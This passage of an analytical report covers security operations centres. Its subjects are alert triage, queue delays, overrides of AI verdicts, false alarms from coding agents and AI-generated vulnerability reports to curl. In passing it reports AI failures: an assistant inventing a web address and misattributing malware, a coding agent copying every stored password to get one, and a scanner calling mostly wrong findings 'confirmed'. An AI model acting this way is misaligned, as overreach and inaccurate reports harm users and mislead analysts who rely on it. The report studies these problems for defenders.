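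The biggest difference is that the puzzle solvers and pathologists had all the evidence in front of them. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months of fieldwork in a university SOC, where two researchers worked as tier 1 analysts. Deciding whether an alert was real took a small fraction of the time spent on it. Most went on copying details between systems and waiting for results. A hurried analyst can therefore save time by collecting less evidence, which neither experiment could measure. Some of the junior analysts in the Dutch SOC did this when they dismissed alerts after a single check.

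A timer on each item also differs from a growing backlog, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge about pathology. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied time pressure while security staff judged an AI's verdicts. Microsoft's trial rewarded speed but offered every group the same rewards. Chowdhury and Tanvir designed an alert-triage experiment for 25 students and 15 practitioners, but left it for future work because they had limited resources and needed ethics approval.

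The experiments make it reasonable to expect that hurried analysts will accept more mistaken all-clears when they see the AI's verdict first, but they can't show how many more.

### How fast intruders move

Security companies often measure "breakout time", the time an intruder takes to get from the first compromised machine to another. CrowdStrike's Global Threat Report (2026) puts the average for criminal groups at 29 minutes in 2025. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds, and in one intrusion data theft began within four minutes of the break-in. *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) reports that the average was 48 minutes a year earlier and almost two hours in CrowdStrike's 2018 report.

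AI has begun to shorten attacks further. Columbus reports CrowdStrike's estimate that AI agents issue about 1,500 commands an hour, compared with dozens for a person. In July 2026 an AI agent completed an entire attack on one of Amazon's decoy systems in 12 minutes and 42 seconds. *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* (Coker, 2026) reports that Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2026* found AI had cut the time for finding passwords, moving between machines and stealing data from days to minutes.

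Not all attacks are this fast yet. Rapid7, another security company, reported in October 2026 that human operators still drove most of the attacks it tracked. Many intruders also prefer to stay hidden. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median of 14 days between break-in and discovery in cases investigated by Mandiant, Google's security company, and 122 days in espionage cases. An alert about such a slow intrusion can wait a few hours, provided that the analyst recognises it.

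Minor alerts have become more urgent because criminal groups now pass access to one another faster. One group often breaks in with a simple trick, such as a malicious advertisement, then hands its access to a second group that carries out ransomware or other serious attacks. Kutscher reports that the median time before this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. The second group still needs time to do damage, but analysts can no longer assume that it will take hours to gain access after a routine malware alert. Kutscher advises treating such alerts as high priority.

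### Seconds per alert and hours in the queue

Figures for how long alerts wait in company SOCs are much harder to find than figures for attackers' speed. The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure has published its own timings for an attack in September 2026, in which intruders broke into its ticketing system and AI agents carried out the rest of the attack. Columbus reports that detection took an average of 19 minutes, the first response took 19 hours and containment took another nine hours. The institute relies on volunteers, who had to assemble in person, so a company with a night shift should respond faster. But judging each alert seconds faster would have made little difference to a 19-hour delay.

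A standard formula from queueing theory shows how such delays can build up even when analysts have enough time overall. If b is the share of an analyst's time taken up by alerts, the average wait is

wait = minutes per alert × b ÷ (1 − b).

The formula assumes that alerts arrive at random, that some take much longer than others and that the analyst takes them in order. At five minutes per alert, the results are:

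| Share of the analyst's time taken up by alerts | Average wait before the analyst opens an alert |
|---|---|
| 80% | 20 minutes |
| 90% | 45 minutes |
| 95% | 1 hour 35 minutes |
| 98% | 4 hours 5 minutes |

When an analyst is busy 90% of the time, the average alert waits 45 minutes, which is longer than the average criminal intruder takes to reach a second machine. At that workload, a small increase in the time per alert makes the wait much longer. If the analyst had to record an answer before seeing the AI's, and this added 14 seconds per alert, as it did per puzzle in the experiment, the average wait would rise to 85 minutes. A rule that improved individual judgements could therefore leave alerts about real attacks unopened for longer.

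Gathering evidence faster shortens the wait. Banstola and colleagues estimate that their evidence-gathering AI assistant saved its heaviest users 30–50% of the time they spent on each ticket, based on analysts' own estimates of how long the work took by hand. A 30% saving would cut the wait in the example from 45 minutes to 6. Even if the analyst used part of the saved time to answer before seeing the AI's verdict, the queue would still be much shorter than before.

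A SOC can also change the order of the queue. If it moved the most urgent tenth of alerts to the front, they would wait about 5 minutes and the rest about 50. That helps only if the ranking is right, and a low-ranked malware alert may be the first sign of a serious attack because one criminal group can quickly hand over to another.

### Containing first and reviewing later

With automatic containment, the first response doesn't wait for a person. When a security tool detects a likely attack, it isolates the machine from the network or disables the user's account. An analyst then reviews the evidence and keeps or lifts the restriction, so the override now undoes an action rather than preventing one. Banstola's assistant, by contrast, has tools that can only read data, so an error wastes an investigation but changes nothing in the systems it examines.

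An analyst can still usefully override containment when lifting it restores nearly everything. An employee who loses the use of a laptop for an hour is annoyed, but the analyst can fix the mistake. While the laptop is contained, a real intruder can't use it to reach other machines, so the analyst has more time to judge the case.

The override is much less useful if the harm has already happened. CrowdStrike's 2026 Threat Hunting Report describes a criminal group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. Disabling the account afterwards would not recover the data, and isolating one machine would not stop an intruder who had already moved to a second. The tool therefore has to detect the attack quickly as well as respond quickly. If detection took 19 minutes, as it did at the Dutch institute, even instant containment would come too late to stop a five-minute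 theft.

A mistaken containment can also do irreversible harm. Reconnecting a hospital's server does not undo the delays to treatment while it was offline. As with escalating an alert, containing first makes sense when the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs the harm it is likely to cause. In the worked example, where 0.6% of alerts are real, containment on every alert would be worthwhile only if stopping an attack prevented at least 167 times as much harm as a mistaken interruption caused. If 90% of a detector's alerts were real, containment would be worthwhile even if a mistaken interruption did almost nine times as much harm as the attack.

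Asking analysts for their own answer first may suit these reviews better than the main queue. If a SOC uses containment only in the most certain cases, there are few to review, so the extra seconds add little delay. An isolated machine is also a strong hint about the AI's verdict, so analysts would ideally read the underlying evidence before learning what the tool concluded.

Published figures for how often people reverse automatic containment are hard to find. Even with those figures, a reversal rate, like any override rate, would not show whether the decisions were right. To check the decisions, a SOC would need to investigate a sample of the restrictions analysts kept and follow up the ones they lifted. It would also need to record how long each mistaken restriction lasted, because the rate counts a reversal after five minutes the same as one after two days.

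## What working security centres record and what their analysts say

At a supercomputing centre in Illinois, about one network alert in 13,000 came from a successful attack, and four of the 11 known successful attacks over four years set off no relevant alert. Such records show real base rates, which experiments can't reproduce. They are much weaker evidence of whether analysts decide correctly, because nobody planted the attacks and most closed alerts are never reopened.

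### Four years of alerts at one centre

Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), analysed 115.6 million alerts that network monitoring software raised at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications between April 2018 and July 2022. The network has more than 17,000 users and a nine-person SOC. The 0.01% figure in earlier sections comes from this SOC.

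Until August 2020 the software raised about 135,000 alerts a day. From December 2020, with better-tuned rules, it raised about 25,000. An automatic system handled 45% of those, for example by blocking the address responsible, which left about 13,800 a day. If nine people working 40-hour weeks shared round-the-clock cover equally, about two would be on duty at any time, and each would have 13 seconds per alert.

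Yang and colleagues sorted the 14.4 million alerts from the later period by cause.

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Benign triggers | 7.06 million | 49% |
| Attack attempts that failed | 3.95 million | 27% |
| Unknown | 3.42 million | 24% |
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |

A failed attack is still an attack, so between 49% and 73% of these alerts were false alarms, depending on what the unknown ones were. The 99.99% calculated for this SOC in the first section includes failed attacks as false alarms.

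The automatic system blocked the failed attempts in the table, so the counts imply that about 57% of the alerts left for people were benign triggers and 43% had an unknown cause. Even researchers working with the SOC's own analysts could not establish afterwards what had set off the unknown ones, and some of those alerts could be attacks that everyone missed.

Benign triggers were hard to recognise partly because other departments ran scanners and web crawlers without telling the SOC. The most persistent "attacker" in the data, active on 573 days, was an undocumented scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the blocking system. The automatic system was deliberately cautious, yet about 39% of the alerts it handled were benign triggers.

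The 1,114 alerts from successful attacks came from three attacks, one of which produced 1,101 of them. In another, somebody used an internal account to mine Bitcoin. This produced a single alert on a day with 24,921 alerts, but the SOC still caught it. The SOC had written a rule for such activity after an earlier intruder mined cryptocurrency there without setting off any alert.

An alert from such a specific rule is much stronger evidence of an attack than another report of network scanning. Analysts can therefore do better than the one in the worked example, who picked alerts at random. All three attacks also involved unusually rare combinations of alerts, so ranking the queue by rarity might help, but Yang and colleagues checked this only in hindsight and only on these three attacks.

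### Attacks that raise no alert

The SOC investigated 11 successful attacks over the four years, and seven of them set off relevant alerts. The alerts for two of those seven are missing from the logs, but incident reports show that they existed. Account owners discovered two of the other four attacks, and outside parties or other tools revealed the rest.

An analyst who made no mistakes would have caught at most seven of the 11 attacks, or 64%, because the other four triggered no alert. Better triage can only raise the share of alerted attacks that people catch. In the terms used earlier, the missing alerts were mistaken all-clears, and rejecting them would have required a threat hunter or a tip from somebody else.

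All four intrusions began with someone using a legitimate user's account. Researchers log in to this network from all over the world, so a login from an unexpected country is weak evidence of an attack. The software was better at detecting intruders who then scanned other computers or guessed passwords. It did not detect those who quietly took credentials or meeting notes, or sent a few phishing emails.

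With only 11 attacks, the true share that raises an alert could be anywhere from about 31% to 89%. It may also be lower than in this sample, which includes only attacks that someone discovered. On the other hand, Yang and colleagues had no access to alerts from individual computers, which might have exposed some of the four attacks that raised no alert.

An alert also has to reach someone in time. In November 2021 an intruder entered a database server through a username that had no password. Two minutes later the server began scanning other computers and set off the first alert. An analyst recognised the attack and cut the server off at 7:11 a.m., almost three and a half hours after the alert. Of the attacks the centre has recorded since 2002, more began outside working hours than within them, but staff discovered most during the working day, with a peak between 8 and 10 a.m. The centre operates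 at all hours, but has fewer people at night.

### Right decisions for the wrong reasons

Yang and colleagues' data show what reached the queue but not how well each analyst judged it. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested the judgement of 12 full-time analysts at a SOC in German-speaking Europe. The analysts had 30 minutes to judge six real cases from their own SOC and explain each decision in writing. They used their usual tools but no AI. The researchers had confirmed the cause of each case from incident records and the SOC's database of its equipment.

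| Case | Correct decisions, of 12 | Valid explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled scan for weaknesses (false alarm) | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' permitted connections (false alarm) | 11 | 1 |
| Windows checking its internet connection (false alarm) | 9 | 2 |
| Unstable Wi-Fi connection (false alarm) | 9 | 3 |
| Blocked connection to an attacker's server (real) | 9 | 5 |
| Quarantined malicious script (real) | 10 | 4 |

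The analysts made the correct decision 60 times out of 72, or 83%. They gave 57 explanations for those correct decisions, and only 22, or 39%, identified the real cause. (The counts by case add up to 23, one more than the published total.)

The 83% combines the two rates that matter for judging overrides. The analysts correctly dismissed false alarms in 41 of 48 cases (85%) and wrongly dismissed real threats in 4 of 24 (17%). In the remaining cases, they upheld the alert or gave no answer. Dismissing every alert would have scored 67%. Both real threats involved something that security software had already blocked, which may have made them look less serious. One of the weakest performers explained a decision with "action was prevented, it is OK". But a computer that tries to contact an attacker's server may well be infected, even if the connection fails.

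The correct answer in the Windows case is debatable. Moosmann and colleagues class it as a false alarm, but in a footnote they call it a true alarm because the machine involved should never have produced that traffic. Counting it as a true alarm would lower the share of correct decisions to 75%.

An analyst who dismisses an alert correctly but for the wrong reason may misjudge the next one. Eleven analysts correctly dismissed the developers' connections, but only one explained that they were harmless because a firewall rule specifically allowed them from the developers' part of the network. Some of the others said the traffic simply felt normal. If an intruder on an accountant's computer made similar connections, an analyst who knew the rule would see that it did not apply, but one who relied on the traffic feeling normal might dismiss the alert.

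The scheduled scan shows the same danger. Eight analysts identified the machine as the SOC's own scanner. An analyst who had instead learned that internal scans are harmless would have dismissed the first alert from the hacked database server in Illinois, because that server was also an internal machine scanning others.

The analysts may have reasoned better than their explanations suggest. They had about five minutes per case, and Moosmann and colleagues accept that some may have known the reason but expressed it badly. The marking was also strict, and "everything is normal" did not count as an explanation, even for a false alarm. People can recognise a familiar pattern without being able to describe it. But they need feedback to learn which patterns to trust, and analysts seldom find out whether they were right to close an alert. A stronger test would be to change the one fact that makes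 each alert harmless and see whether the analysts change their decisions.

Experience and confidence did not reliably predict who could explain a decision. A participant with more than ten years in IT gave one of the weakest sets of explanations. The three best performers compared several fields in the logs, checked the equipment database and looked for related activity. Many participants complained of missing information, but nearly all of it was in the systems available to them. These findings fit the Dutch experiment described earlier, in which junior analysts who followed a written procedure wrongly dismissed fewer alerts.

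### An AI assistant on live tickets

Banstola and colleagues compared their AI assistant's drafts with what analysts filed on 108 real tickets at a university SOC between late April and July 2026. Six analysts used the assistant, and three of them handled 100 of the tickets. The analysts kept some or all of the assistant's text on 91% of tickets, its verdict on 67% and its recommendation on 69%.

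The published counts imply this breakdown of verdicts:

| AI's verdict | Analyst: benign | Analyst: uncertain | Analyst: malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts made the verdict less serious on 34 tickets and more serious on two. They never overturned a verdict of "benign". They also deleted the action the AI proposed on 34 tickets and never added an action the AI had not proposed.

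The analysts studied by Banstola and colleagues accepted all 38 of the AI's all-clears. All 38 were plausibly correct, because successful attacks are so rare, but their acceptance provides no evidence that the analysts would have noticed a mistaken one. Analysts in Microsoft's trial did accept mistaken all-clears. Banstola and colleagues take their analysts' edits as some reassurance that people do not trust the AI too much, but the edits show only that analysts were willing to dismiss its warnings.

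Nobody independently established which verdicts were right. The analysts had read the AI's reasoning before deciding, so their verdicts aren't a separate check on it. They also chose which tickets to give the assistant, and managers allowed only experienced analysts to use it. Banstola and colleagues suggest that independent analysts could reinvestigate some of the tickets.

**Outright conflicts.** In all seven cases where the AI and the analyst reached opposite verdicts, the AI said "malicious" and the analyst said "benign". The researchers found one clear AI error among these cases. A computer had contacted a public service that reports a machine's internet address, as some password-stealing malware does. The alert linked to an example of such malware as background reading, and the AI reported that example as though it were on the computer.

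The researchers considered the other six judgement calls. Five depended on how much weight to give an address's clean reputation when the traffic matched a known attack pattern. The analysts closed four of those five tickets as benign because the firewall had already dropped the traffic. Yang and colleagues would probably call such traffic a failed attack if the pattern match was correct. The analysts and the AI may therefore have disagreed more about whether a blocked attack should be called "malicious" than about what happened.

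Of the 26 tickets that the AI marked uncertain and analysts closed as benign, 15 came from one rule about Cloudflare tunnels. A tunnel makes a computer on a private network reachable from the internet, and intruders use tunnels to control machines they have broken into. The AI found these alerts suspicious enough to withhold a verdict, but the analysts knew that students at this university often set up tunnels on their own devices.

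The analysts had a better estimate of the base rate in Bayes' rule, which none of the AI's tools could supply. That is a good reason to dismiss most tunnel alerts, but an intruder's tunnel would trigger the same detection rule. An analyst needs further evidence to dismiss an alert safely, such as whether the device is a student's laptop or a payroll server. An analyst who remembers only that these alerts are usually harmless will miss the exception, as with the developers' traffic in Moosmann and colleagues' exercise.

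On 26 tickets, analysts deleted the AI's stated doubts and filed a benign verdict. They may have had good reasons, but later readers will not know that the case was uncertain, which makes a mistaken dismissal harder to find.

### Evidence that analysts can check quickly

Hardly anyone used the assistant at first. It reported its search results as text, and analysts wanted proof that they were genuine. One insisted on repeating every search by hand, so the assistant saved no time. In late May the researchers made the software attach a screenshot of each page it consulted. Analysts had used the assistant on only three tickets in the four weeks before the change, but they used it on 48% of all tickets in the last four weeks of the study.

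The screenshots helped because a separate program, not the language model, captured them. A language model can invent a sentence about a search result, but the screenshots let analysts confirm the result at a glance. After the change, analysts kept at least some of the screenshots in their own reports on 90% of tickets. The researchers made other improvements during the study, so the screenshots may not explain all of the growth.

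A screenshot can prove that a page exists without showing that it is relevant. In the malware error, the AI had looked up the malware in a public database and found a genuine page about a real threat that had nothing to do with the computer. To catch that mistake, an analyst had to ask how the malware was connected to the computer. On another ticket, the AI invented a suspicious web address, which the analyst discovered by asking where it came from. Analysts sent the assistant at least one follow-up message on only 17 of the 108 tickets.

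Analysts could also rewrite the assistant's instructions to suit their own methods. When they did, a typical final report overlapped 98% with the AI's draft, compared with 70% under the original instructions. This made the assistant more useful to them but perhaps a worse check on their work, because an AI that follows an analyst's routine may skip the same steps the analyst would. The pathologists described earlier gave more weight to an AI's wrong estimate when it resembled their own mistake.

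### Exclusions that outlast their reasons

Exclusions added to detection rules also record decisions to silence a whole type of alert. In their August 2026 study of SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran counted 1,642 changes over nine years that added exclusions and 304 that removed them. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 86% ended up with narrower coverage than they started with.

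The counts come from a program that compares successive versions of each rule. Dhananjeyan checked a sample by hand and found that the program was right about 83% of the changes it had classed as added exclusions, so the true number is probably nearer 1,360. The program also misses some kinds of narrowing, such as a single broad exclusion that replaces several specific ones.

When maintainers did remove an exclusion, they did so within a year about three-quarters of the time. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that people usually review a rule because it has raised a useless alert. An exclusion stops those alerts, so it also removes the usual reason to review the rule again. Maintainers were no quicker to remove exclusions from a rule that was the collection's only protection against an attack technique.

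One rule watches for programs that load a Windows component for managing backup copies of files. Backup software does this routinely, and so does ransomware just before it encrypts a victim's data. By the end of the study, the rule had 24 exclusions. One covers everything in the "Program Files" folder, where most Windows applications are installed. According to a comment in the rule, users should replace this exclusion with the exact applications they have, but the broad version has been in the public rule for three and a half years.

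Some exclusions are much easier for an intruder to exploit than others. About 64% of those that name a file or folder would apply to a program an ordinary user could create, often just by giving it the right filename. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran recommend starting any review with the 12% that are both broad and this easy to satisfy. They would leave alone the 18% that name a specific file in a protected folder.

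The study does not show that any of these exclusions let an attack through. SigmaHQ is a shared library rather than one SOC's rules, and a broad exclusion may be sensible if the excluded software runs everywhere. But organisations that copy the rules also copy exclusions written for other people's networks.

### Why interviews and surveys disagree

Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) interviewed 18 analysts and managers for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, and 15 said that false positives were not a major problem. Alahmadi and colleagues (2022) interviewed 21 people at seven SOCs for a paper with "99% False Positives" in its title. The 99% is one lead analyst's estimate, not a measurement.

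The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Kokulu and colleagues asked whether false positives were a problem, and an analyst can receive many false positives without considering them a problem. All their participants adjusted rules to remove false positives, and some were proud of how well this worked. Some analysts also don't count benign triggers as false positives, so an analyst at a SOC where nearly every alert is a benign trigger could honestly say that false positives are rare.

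In interviews, Alahmadi and colleagues heard about a SOC customer that sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to delete data, so every sale set off an alarm. The SOC could not switch the rule off because the rule also detected real attacks. A manager in Kokulu and colleagues' study described the same trade-off, saying it was possible to eliminate every false positive but that some real attacks would then go unnoticed.

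Incentives also affect what people escalate. An engineer told Alahmadi and colleagues that analysts who monitor other companies' networks are often afraid not to report something, so they raise many alarms with customers. The university analysts in Banstola and colleagues' study mostly moved verdicts away from escalation. Under the earlier cost rule, an outsourced SOC has reason to escalate more, because the customer pays for much of the investigation while the SOC takes the blame for a missed attack. The two groups could therefore decide differently about the same alert even if they were equally skilled.

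Surveys reach more people than interviews but give less detail. The *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025) reports that false positives remain the leading operational burden, in contrast to Kokulu and colleagues' interviews. The newest SANS SOC survey (SANS, 2026), of 444 practitioners and 69 executives, found that 79% of SOCs use AI or machine learning tools but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. Without one, a SOC may have no consistent record of when its analysts overrode the AI.

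Poor visibility, meaning that SOC staff do not know what is on the network or what it is doing, was the most common complaint in Kokulu and colleagues' interviews, where 71% of analysts and 60% of managers raised it. In the 2026 survey, 24% of leaders also named it as their biggest barrier, ahead of staff shortages, according to a SANS press release (SANS, 2026). Poor visibility makes both kinds of override harder. An analyst who doesn't know whose scanner is running can't confidently dismiss the alerts it triggers, and attacks on a machine that nobody monitors raise no alerts.

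Figures for unread alerts vary too. Fuchs's figure of nearly half comes from a 2025 SANS survey, and the company TandemTrace sponsored the paper. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) gives an average of 28%, from a survey of 250 professionals by the company Prophet Security. Both numbers depend on what respondents count as an alert. Alahmadi and colleagues' advisers distinguished alerts, which individual tools raise, from alarms, which a SIEM produces by combining alerts. Teams are also small, most commonly two to ten people according to Crowley's *SANS SOC Survey 2025*. A team of nine could not investigate each of the 13,800 alerts a day left over in Illinois, but it might easily read every ticket in a queue that software or an outside company had already filtered.

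The same difference explains why attacks seem much more common in some records than in others. Analysts in Banstola and colleagues' study closed 22% of their tickets as malicious, while successful attacks caused 0.01% of the alerts in Yang and colleagues' study of an Illinois centre. The tickets were a selected group, and "malicious" could include failed attacks. Counting failed attacks at the Illinois centre too raises its figure to 27%.

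In Prophet Security's survey, 60% of respondents said that an alert nobody investigated had later become a serious incident. This figure counts respondents, so it doesn't measure how likely an uninvestigated alert is to be a real attack. An organisation that received 3,000 alerts a day and left 28% of them uninvestigated would accumulate more than 300,000 such alerts in a year, and one serious incident among them would be enough for its staff to answer yes.

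## How AI tools add false alarms and remove them

AI adds to the work of security staff in three ways. Coding agents do things on company computers that detectors mistake for an intrusion. People use AI to write reports of software flaws, and many of these reports are wrong. AI detectors and triage tools give wrong answers with high confidence. But AI triage also closes many false alarms before anyone has to read them.

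### Coding agents that look like intruders

A coding agent is an AI program that writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. Fishbein examined about 73,000 AI-related alerts at Intezer's customers, which were only 0.43% of the 16.9 million alerts in the data. Their monthly number rose by 685%, or almost eightfold, between February and June 2026. The same article later gives the growth as 18-fold in six months, perhaps for a longer period. These are totals, so some of the growth may come from customers that Intezer added during that time.

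Intezer sells automatic triage, so it benefits if companies expect more alerts than people can handle. It also decided which alerts counted as noise, and nobody outside the company checked those decisions.

In one case, a rule warned that PowerShell, a Windows tool for running commands, might have opened a "reverse shell", a connection that lets an intruder control a computer from outside. OpenAI's coding agent Codex had started PowerShell to run a script from the developer's own project. The full command showed that the script was only looking for a free port on the computer itself. This gives an analyst good grounds to dismiss the alert, but the analyst has to read the command to find them because the alert's name doesn't include this information.

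Severity ratings were also a poor guide. A single rule at one customer produced 55% of the "critical" verdicts. The rule treated the use of a Windows program for unpacking files as a sign that an intruder was copying tools between machines, when a coding agent was setting up its workspace. For the noisiest rules, 77% to 99% of the AI-related alerts were harmless.

Agents also weaken a clue that analysts used to rely on. If an employee knew nothing about a suspicious command run from their account, an intruder had probably run it. Now an agent may have run it with the employee's permissions while the employee was doing something else. Fishbein suggests running agents in an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine, partly because this makes their activity easier to tell apart from the user's. Analysts would then have new evidence to use when they take a second look at an alert.

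### What dismissing them all would lose

Fishbein sorted the AI-related alerts into three groups. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| | Share | Approximate number | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 94.1% | 68,700 | The installer for Claude's desktop application |
| Genuine exposure | 5.8% | 4,200 | An agent that opened a tunnel to the public internet |
| Real attack | 0.02% | 15 | A phishing email posing as an invitation from Google's Gemini |

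An analyst who dismissed every AI-related alert would be right 99.98% of the time but would miss about 15 attacks.

The confirmed attacks were mainly phishing emails that used well-known AI brands as bait, and none came from a company's own agent. A SOC that dismissed only the alerts set off by its own agents would have missed none of these attacks, but dismissing every alert that mentioned an AI product would have missed most or all of them. A rule for dismissing these alerts should depend on which program acted, not on whether "Claude" or "Gemini" appears in the text.

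The 4,200 exposures are harder to classify. Nobody was attacking, so each alert is a false alarm in the sense used so far, but the exposure should still be fixed. One agent that needed a single stored password on a Mac copied every password on the machine into a temporary file to get it. An analyst who correctly concludes that there was no attack and closes that alert leaves the passwords exposed.

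Many developers start their agents with a setting that stops them asking permission before they act. This setting was both the biggest exposure and the biggest source of false alarms. In every example that Fishbein examined, the developer was doing legitimate work. But in a publicly documented attack, malicious code ran freely because someone had started a coding agent with this setting. Excluding such agents from alerts would remove many false alarms, but it might also remove the only alert from an attack like this.

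Intezer's system classified 79.8% of the AI-related alerts as benign but closed 81.7% automatically, so it must have closed at least 1,400 alerts that it had classified as suspicious or malicious. Those closures may have been sensible, but Fishbein does not report how many of the 4,200 exposures were among the alerts that nobody saw.

### False reports of software flaws

Programmers who maintain software face a similar problem when outsiders send them reports of vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit. The best-documented case is curl, a free tool for transferring data that is used in phones, cars and servers. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has published figures on the reports for several years. From 2019 the project paid a reward, or "bounty", for genuine vulnerabilities.

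Stenberg uses the term "AI slop" for reports in which an AI has invented or badly misunderstood a flaw. In December 2024, slop made up about 7% of submissions, according to Stenberg's weekly letter (2024), *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2024*. Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that the share had reached about 20% by July 2025, and that only 5% of that year's reports had turned out genuine. Three or four people spent half an hour to three hours each on every report. At those rates, the team spent 30 to 240 hours for every genuine vulnerability.

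Obvious AI slop explains only part of this. Without it, the share of genuine reports would have risen from 5% to just over 6%. The other three-quarters of submissions were neither genuine vulnerabilities nor clearly AI-generated, although Stenberg suspected AI in many of them.

The team also could not safely have ignored everything that involved AI. In one week of December 2025, two of the six new reports were slop, but people had used AI tools to find all three vulnerabilities then waiting for publication, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*.

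The curl project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. Stenberg (2026) called this "an attempt to reduce the terror reporting" in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*. Submissions soon fell sharply, but the project also changed reporting systems at the same time, so ending the rewards may not have been the only cause.

### Why true reports are harder to handle

The flood of reports returned in March 2026, but their quality was much better. By late April, slop was no longer a problem and 15–16% of reports were genuine (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*). Almost every report showed signs of AI use. Maintainers of Firefox, the Linux kernel, Python and more than 20 other projects told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend. In May, curl received more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate (Stenberg, 2026, *curl up 2026 summary*).

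In a later post, Stenberg called this combination of high volume and high quality "much harder" to deal with than slop. A reviewer can stop working on a false report as soon as something disproves it. For a genuine one, the curl team has to:

1. confirm the flaw and judge how serious it is
2. write and test a fix
3. work out which past versions have the flaw
4. write a public advisory and agree on it with the person who reported the flaw.

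Organisations that use curl then have to install the new version. A team can also discourage false reports by removing the reward or banning the people who send them, but neither step fixes a genuine flaw.

Skipping reports is also harder to justify when more of them are genuine. Under the earlier rule, a report with a 5% chance of being genuine is worth reading if the harm from missing a vulnerability would be more than 20 times the burden of reading the report. At 15.5%, the threshold falls to about 6.5 times. The maintainers therefore had more reason to read each report, even though they were running out of time to do so.

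To limit the work, they accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, and Stenberg described the relief as almost immediate. From late October they asked people to submit less serious reports in public, so that others could help assess them. They also became stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. In signal detection terms, they moved their cutoff, as overloaded reviewers should according to the queueing model described earlier. But they will also reject more borderline flaws, some of which may matter to somebody.

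Despite the pressure, the curl team did not start dismissing AI reports out of habit. In September 2026 an Anthropic employee used the company's AI scanner to find a flaw that could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. It was only the third vulnerability since 2021 that the project rated high severity. If the team had learned from the slop of 2025 to reject anything written by an AI, they would have thrown this report away. Instead, they confirmed the flaw within hours and released the next version two weeks early, according to Stenberg.

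The maintainers had an advantage over most SOC analysts because the report included a program that reproduced the flaw, which they could run to check the claim. An analyst can't rerun an intruder's login to find out who was behind it. AI has made programs that demonstrate flaws much easier to produce.

An outside body can also review the curl team's dismissals. One reporter appealed when the team decided that a bug was too unlikely to cause harm to count as a vulnerability. MITRE, the organisation that handles such disputes, agreed with the team after more than four months. The decision is encouraging, but it is little evidence of how often the team is right, because this was the project's first such dispute since it began assigning its own vulnerability numbers.

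### Scanners that overstate what they find

In 2026, Anthropic's AI model Mythos and its OSS Scanner, a service for important open-source projects, scanned curl's code and reported findings as security vulnerabilities. The Mythos report described its findings as "confirmed". The curl team disagreed with most of the two tools' claims, as Stenberg described in several posts, including *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

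| Curl team's judgement | Mythos (May) | OSS Scanner (November) |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 1 | 36 |
| No bug | 3 | 4 |
| Total claimed | 5 | 45 |

Of OSS Scanner's 45 findings, five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, and four were wrong. This means 40 findings (89%) were false alarms if only vulnerabilities count, but 41 (91%) correctly identified a problem in the code. The ordinary bugs are much like a SOC's benign triggers. By November the team had become stricter about what it counted as a vulnerability, so some of the 36 might have qualified a year earlier.

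In one of the four remaining findings, the AI recommended a change to code that was already correct, and the change would have created the vulnerability it was meant to fix.

### What practitioners report about AI's reliability

In the 2026 SANS AI Survey of 536 IT and security professionals, 63% reported "significant shortcomings" in how AI detects or responds to threats, well above the previous year's share, according to Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks turns out to be a skeptical human*. The most common complaints were false positives, failure to spot new threats, and confident answers that proved wrong.

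These are opinions, and the article gives neither the exact question nor a definition of "significant". The share of practitioners actively using AI in their security work grew from half to 78% over the same year, so more of them had a chance to see it fail, which could explain the rise even if the tools did not get worse.

Two-thirds of respondents said that AI had misdirected them at least once in the past year, and 9% said more than 20 times. An analyst who asked an AI 20 questions a day for 220 working days would ask 4,400 in total, so even 20 bad answers would be an error rate below 0.5%. But people can only report the mistakes they noticed, so an analyst who accepted a mistaken all-clear and never heard of the attack would not report it.

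Matt Bromiley, a SANS instructor, told Help Net Security that practitioners are comfortable letting AI classify threats but "far less comfortable letting it confirm a true positive". In Microsoft's trial, however, the clearest harm came when the AI wrongly dismissed threats. Analysts who mainly doubt an AI when it reports an attack may be guarding against the less dangerous error.

People's stated views on AI also differ from what their employers buy. Only 8% of 168 security leaders surveyed by the company Filigran said they would trust AI to make security decisions without human approval (Maundrill, 2026, *AI Threats and Alert Fatigue Challenge Cybersecurity Teams*). Yet Intezer's customers let its system close most of their AI-related alerts without human approval.

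*State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports that 72% of teams already using AI in the Prophet Security survey mentioned earlier said it had cut investigation time by at least a quarter. But 46% of the teams that had built their own AI tools had scrapped or replaced them, a finding that favors Prophet Security because it sells ready-made tools. *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored* (Davison, 2026) reports that a common measure of success in the same survey was "fewer false positives requiring analyst review". That number falls whenever an AI closes more alerts, including ones it should have left open.

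### How well an AI agent rejects false alarms

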